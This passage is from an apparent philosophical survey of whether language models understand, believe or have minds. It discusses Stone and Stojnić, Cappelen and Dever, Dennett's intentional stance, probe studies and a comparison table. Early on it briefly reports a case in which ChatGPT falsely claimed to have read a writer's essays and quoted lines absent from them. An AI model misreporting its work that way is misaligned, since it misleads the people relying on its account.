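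*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) describes a doctor who wants Mary to get her medication at six and thinks she is in Room 9. The doctor points to the room and tells the nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the doctor's watch stopped an hour ago, at four. If the nurse gives Jane the medication at seven, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed the instructions, because the words meant something the doctor did not intend.

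The doctor did intend to say *something*, though, so the example shows only that meaning can depart from a speaker's intention, not that it can exist without one. Stone and Stojnić argue more persuasively from a 2025 case in which ChatGPT told the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it had read every word of her essays, and it quoted lines that weren't in them. Anyone who calls those statements false is treating them as meaningful.

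Stone and Stojnić deliberately leave open whether a chatbot means anything by its sentences. A railway station sign can correctly show that a train is delayed without understanding what a train is. So even if a model's output is meaningful, the model could still lack understanding, like the box.

### Going the whole hog

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever also distinguish systems that have minds from systems that don't, but they place ChatGPT on the same side as people. They start from the ordinary observation that when somebody asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They argue that anything that reliably answers questions about a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows things has beliefs. In their view, answering is also an action, actions come from intentions, and intentions involve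 goals. Together these claims give ChatGPT nearly a whole mind, though Cappelen and Dever leave consciousness aside.

A sceptic will say that Cappelen and Dever's first step assumes what they need to prove. They reply that people are excellent at detecting minds. If pressed, they would put the success rate well over 99%, since hardly anyone mistakes a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for a machine. They also argue that thought experiments such as Searle's show only that the evidence *could* mislead. They compare this to finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, where the mere possibility that he is innocent is no reason to doubt his guilt.

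The 99% is less impressive than it sounds, because it comes from familiar things such as people and refrigerators. Suppose somebody starts out undecided about whether a system has a mind, giving it a 50% chance, and then has a long, sensible conversation with it. Suppose also that a system with a mind would manage this 95% of the time. If a mindless system would almost never manage it, the conversation practically settles the question. But if a mindless system trained on human writing would manage it 90% of the time, the probability rises only to

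0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%.

These numbers are invented, and Cappelen and Dever could reasonably ask why anyone should believe the 90%. But developers do train language models to produce text like people's. This is more like finding Jones with the knife on a film set than like the bare possibility that he is innocent. *AI and World Models* (2026) calls the human ability to detect mental states "highly unreliable", because people instinctively attribute a mind to anything that converses. That seems too harsh about how people judge one another, but it is a fair warning about how they judge chatbots.

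Cappelen and Dever are more convincing when they defend models against particular sceptical arguments. Many sceptics describe a model's mechanism and conclude that the model is "just" that mechanism. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, attributes models' outputs mainly to computational pattern processing rather than to belief or comprehension. Cappelen and Dever point out that a van Gogh is pigment suspended in oil and also a work of art. Processing patterns might likewise be how a system has beliefs.

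They also discuss the puzzle of a farmer who has to get a fox, a chicken and some grain across a river. When the boat was big enough for everything, ChatGPT still gave a complicated series of crossings. But when the user told it to read carefully and not assume it had seen the puzzle before, it put everything in the boat at once. Its first answer was therefore poor evidence that it *couldn't* understand the puzzle.

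### From a thermostat to a person

Daniel Dennett doubts that there is a sharp line between mechanical processing and semantic understanding. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) grants, for the sake of argument, that a thermostat can believe the room is too cold. This is too generous, because nothing about the device makes its state about heat in particular. Engineers could connect it to other equipment and use it to control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train.

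Dennett imagines engineers giving a thermostat an eye that recognizes shivering people and an ear so that somebody can tell it how cold the room is. They teach it enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and it learns to buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything else, since information about shivering doesn't help control a train. Eventually it could only be used to keep rooms warm. Dennett says that it then has beliefs about heat, although there was no "magic moment" at which it acquired them.

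This is a good argument against the view that a single extra part turns a mechanism into a mind. But a gradual process can still produce a difference in kind. The small network that learned addition modulo 113 changed its weights by tiny amounts, yet it went from memorizing sums to using a rule that worked for new ones. We can see that these two methods are different without finding the exact step at which the change happened.

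A gradualist also has to say what comes in degrees, and complexity alone is not an adequate answer. A letter-matcher that searches for 10,000 phrases instead of one word is more complex but hardly any closer to reading if it looks up each phrase separately. Dennett's additions to the thermostat seem to matter because they work together. The device's auditory input can correct its visual input, and both can affect how much fuel it buys.

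### Several abilities under one word

If there are several such improvements, a system may have some of them and lack others. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the debate this way, with the same machine counting as understanding on some accounts but not on others. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) says that current models have substantial functional understanding in limited domains but lack the body, continuous learning and stable internal state that human-like understanding would need. According to *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), models can learn from text how to talk about quenching a thirst, but the words probably aren't meaningful to them because they have never been thirsty.

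The main evidence for this position is that the abilities can occur separately. Models have defined a rhyme scheme correctly and then failed to supply a rhyme. People can know that Noah built the Ark and still answer when asked how many animals Moses took aboard.

Cappelen and Dever use "atomist" for someone who grants a model one mental ability but not the related ones, a view they find hard to take seriously. They imagine that Adam asks Claude for the capital of Spain, and Claude answers "Madrid". Adam agrees that Claude has answered his question but denies that it knows the answer. Yet he judges what other people know by their answers, so he seems to be applying a double standard. He also can't explain why Claude keeps getting such questions right.

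Adam has reason to be cautious. A correct answer from a person is good evidence of wider knowledge because the two usually go together in people. If they go together less often in models, the same answer from a model is weaker evidence. But that alone doesn't entitle Adam to deny that Claude knows. He could test for wider knowledge by asking which country Madrid is the capital of, or by having Claude plan a trip that includes a visit to the Spanish parliament. If Claude did well on many such tasks, it would be hard to see what Adam thought was missing.

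This position is much more helpful to the warehouse manager, who needs to know whether a robot will stop when told "That's far enough", than to someone who wants to know whether *anyone* is there to understand the question. A list of abilities, however long, may not answer that.

### The intentional stance

A manager who only needs to predict the robot could use any of three strategies that Dennett describes. The *physical stance* means predicting from a thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics, as when calculating how fast the box accelerates. The *design stance* means assuming that a thing will do what its designer meant it to do, so people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The *intentional stance* means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting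 that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in great detail is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word".

Dennett doesn't count a lectern as a believer, even though it behaves exactly as it would if it believed that it was at the centre of the civilized world and wanted to stay there. He excludes it because this description predicts nothing that we didn't already know, and the cardboard box fails for the same reason.

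The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a better objection. Suppose Martians could predict everything people do by calculating the movements of particles. They wouldn't need the intentional stance, so perhaps people are believers only in the eyes of less intelligent observers. Dennett replies with an example in which Mrs. Gardner says on the phone, "You're coming home early?", learns that the boss is coming to dinner and asks the caller to pick up some wine on the way. A human who overhears her predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way. It would miss that the two people would probably have arrived with a bottle even if they had taken another road or gone to a different shop, which is true however intelligent the observer is.

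The Martians also pose a problem for the common argument that nobody needs to attribute understanding to a machine because a purely mechanical account is enough to explain what it does. *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?* (Garrido-Merchán and Blanco, 2022) makes this argument, but the Martians could make it about people too.

The intentional stance separates the two warehouse robots quite well. "It wants to obey orders to stop" correctly predicts the letter-matcher's behavior while staff write only "Stop", but fails when someone writes "Do not stop". Knowing the program's rule gives the right prediction in both cases, whereas no rule that simple would predict the reading robot's behavior.

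Block's lookup table is a harder case for Dennett. Anyone who knew Aunt Bertha's opinions could predict the table's replies for an hour, but the table has no opinions. Dennett could answer that nobody can build it. He points out that even a 10% increase in what a system has to handle can make its design ten or more times as complex, so a real machine that handles many situations must have a compact way of representing them. This is a good reason to take successful prediction as *evidence* of the right kind of internal organization, but also a reason to think that the organization matters rather than the prediction.

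Some writers think the inner workings matter less. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that a machine needs only an input-output architecture comparable to a human brain's, whatever structure supports it. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) locates meaning in how people receive a model's text rather than in any property of the model. But a robot that keeps rolling after the instruction "That's far enough" has missed something, even if nobody is there to interpret what it does.

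### Three ways the line might fail

The half-improved thermostat is a borderline case. Biology has others. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) reports that researchers now study cognition in bacteria, plants and slime moulds. Such cases make the line vague, but the vagueness is harmless. Nobody can name the day a child first understood "stop", yet a newborn doesn't understand it and a ten-year-old does. If the warehouse manager needs a cut-off, 18 correct responses out of 20 may work as well as 19.

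Conflicts between criteria are more serious. Suppose a model passes both halves of the test with notes and has internal states that control its answers in the right way, but has neither intentions nor experiences. Two philosophers could disagree about whether it understands, and no cut-off would settle the disagreement, because they are applying different criteria.

Medicine had a similar problem with death. Before ventilators, a person's breathing, heartbeat and brain activity all stopped within minutes of each other, so it hardly mattered which one doctors checked. Ventilators could keep the heart beating after the brain had stopped working, so doctors had to decide which criterion to use for death. Competence, intentions and experience usually occur together in people too, but an AI may have some of them without the others.

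Even a single mental state, such as belief, can be divided into separate criteria. Millière and Buckner report four conditions that Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed for counting an internal state as a belief. The state should track the truth, fit logically with the system's other beliefs, be readable by the same method on every subject, and guide what the system does. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that other researchers had trained to tell true statements from false ones, the probes did worse than chance on negated versions of those statements. The probes may have detected a feature that merely correlates with truth in simple sentences. Results like these cast doubt on the assumption that a single line separates understanding from mechanism, though each criterion can still have a clear line of its own.

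A system may also respond to meaning in one domain and to surface form in another, much as a tourist may understand French menus but not French newspapers. Millière and Buckner note that models that can solve advanced mathematical problems have failed variations on the question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. This rules out a single verdict on the whole model, but the distinction can still apply to one kind of response at a time.

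But the domain must not be too small. If it contains only the notes "Stop" and "Go", the letter-matcher understands everything in it. Testers therefore have to choose the domain before they see the results and include notes like "Do not stop", where responding to the form differs from responding to the meaning.

Form and meaning can also contribute to the same response. The toy robot that learned only from "Stop" and "Go" gave the letters and the order the word expresses a weight of 0.5 each, so each contributes half of the braking score when the robot brakes for "Stop". There is then no simple answer to whether it responded to the meaning. If the weights were 0.9 for the order and 0.1 for the letters, most people would probably say it did, and if the weights were reversed, they would probably say it didn't. The cases in between are vague, even though the two causes remain distinct.

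The distinction would be in doubt if tracking meaning were only tracking many surface cues. Cappelen and Dever imagine a mathematician who proves theorems by making chalk marks and watching the audience's faces, much as Hans watched his questioner. They say that if he can do this for any theorem, he is simply a mathematician. But he could not do it in front of an audience that knew no mathematics, so the example shows only that he and the audience can do mathematics together.

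They are right about the general point, because every system has to track meaning through something else. The light on Dennett's box B depends only on bits, yet it still changes colour with the truth of the sentence. Using a set of cues would be a way of tracking meaning if the cues kept giving the right response to new paraphrases and negations. If they worked only for notes like those in training, they would be a longer version of the letter-matcher's rule.

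### Six systems compared

The table applies five criteria to six systems. "Trivially" means that a system responds the same way to notes with the same meaning only because it ignores all notes.

| | Selective response | Meaning-invariance | Meaning-sensitivity | States that cause behaviour through what they track | Original meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | to force | trivially | no | no | no |
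| Thermostat | to temperature | trivially | no | disputed | no |
| Letter-matching robot | to letters | no | no | disputed | no |
| Language model | yes | often; disputed | often; disputed | in some cases; disputed | disputed |
| Language model controlling a robot | yes | disputed | disputed | disputed | disputed |
| Person | yes | mostly | mostly | yes; disputed | disputed |

The thermostat's metal strip controls the heating because it tracks the temperature. The letter-matcher has a state that tracks letters and controls the brakes. An engineer made the connection in both machines, so whether they count in the fourth column depends on whether the reason for the connection has to lie in the system's own history, as it does for a rat that learns to press a bar. Even if the letter-matcher counts, it is no closer to understanding orders, because its state tracks only letters.

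Both sides accept that the language model often handles paraphrases and negations correctly but sometimes fails. A sceptic takes the failures as signs that the successes also depend on surface form, whereas Cappelen and Dever compare them to human lapses. The right interpretation may differ from one model and task to another.

In the fourth column, the experiments that changed features inside models support a "yes" for the particular states involved. Titus would want evidence that such states typically drive the model's behaviour. Cappelen and Dever think that models have minds, but they are cautious here. They argue that a state that responds to pictures of dogs' snouts doesn't represent snouts merely because a researcher gives it that label.

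The most disputed claim is that a model has original meaning. If *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* is right, a model can't even borrow meaning from the people who wrote its training text. Cappelen and Dever reply that people borrow meaning too, for instance when they learn the word "quark" from other speakers. In *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, Krzanowski (2025) argues that even consciousness would not be enough to give a model meaning of its own, since a person can be fully conscious while copying hieroglyphs they can't read.

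A robot body adds new evidence and new ways to fail. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes programs called language agents, which keep written files of their beliefs, desires and plans and consult them before acting. If a robot works this way, a tester can change "The charger is on the left" to "The charger is on the right" and see whether the robot turns right. Turning right would show that the file guides the robot's movements, but not that the model understands the sentence. A separate part of the robot might control the brakes, so good scores on written answers don't guarantee good scores on actions. Cappelen and Dever leave robots out of their argument, and *Agentic Large Language Models* says there is still little evidence about how tools, cameras and the ability to act change the answers. The body matters to original meaning mainly if the robot learned from using it.

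Two of the cells for people are also in dispute. Kim's exclusion argument challenges the fourth, because a person's neurons seem to do all the causing by themselves. Dennett would reject a "yes" in the fifth, since he thinks human thoughts get their meaning the way a drinks machine's states do, by being useful for something. If he is right, original meaning can't separate people from machines, because neither has it.
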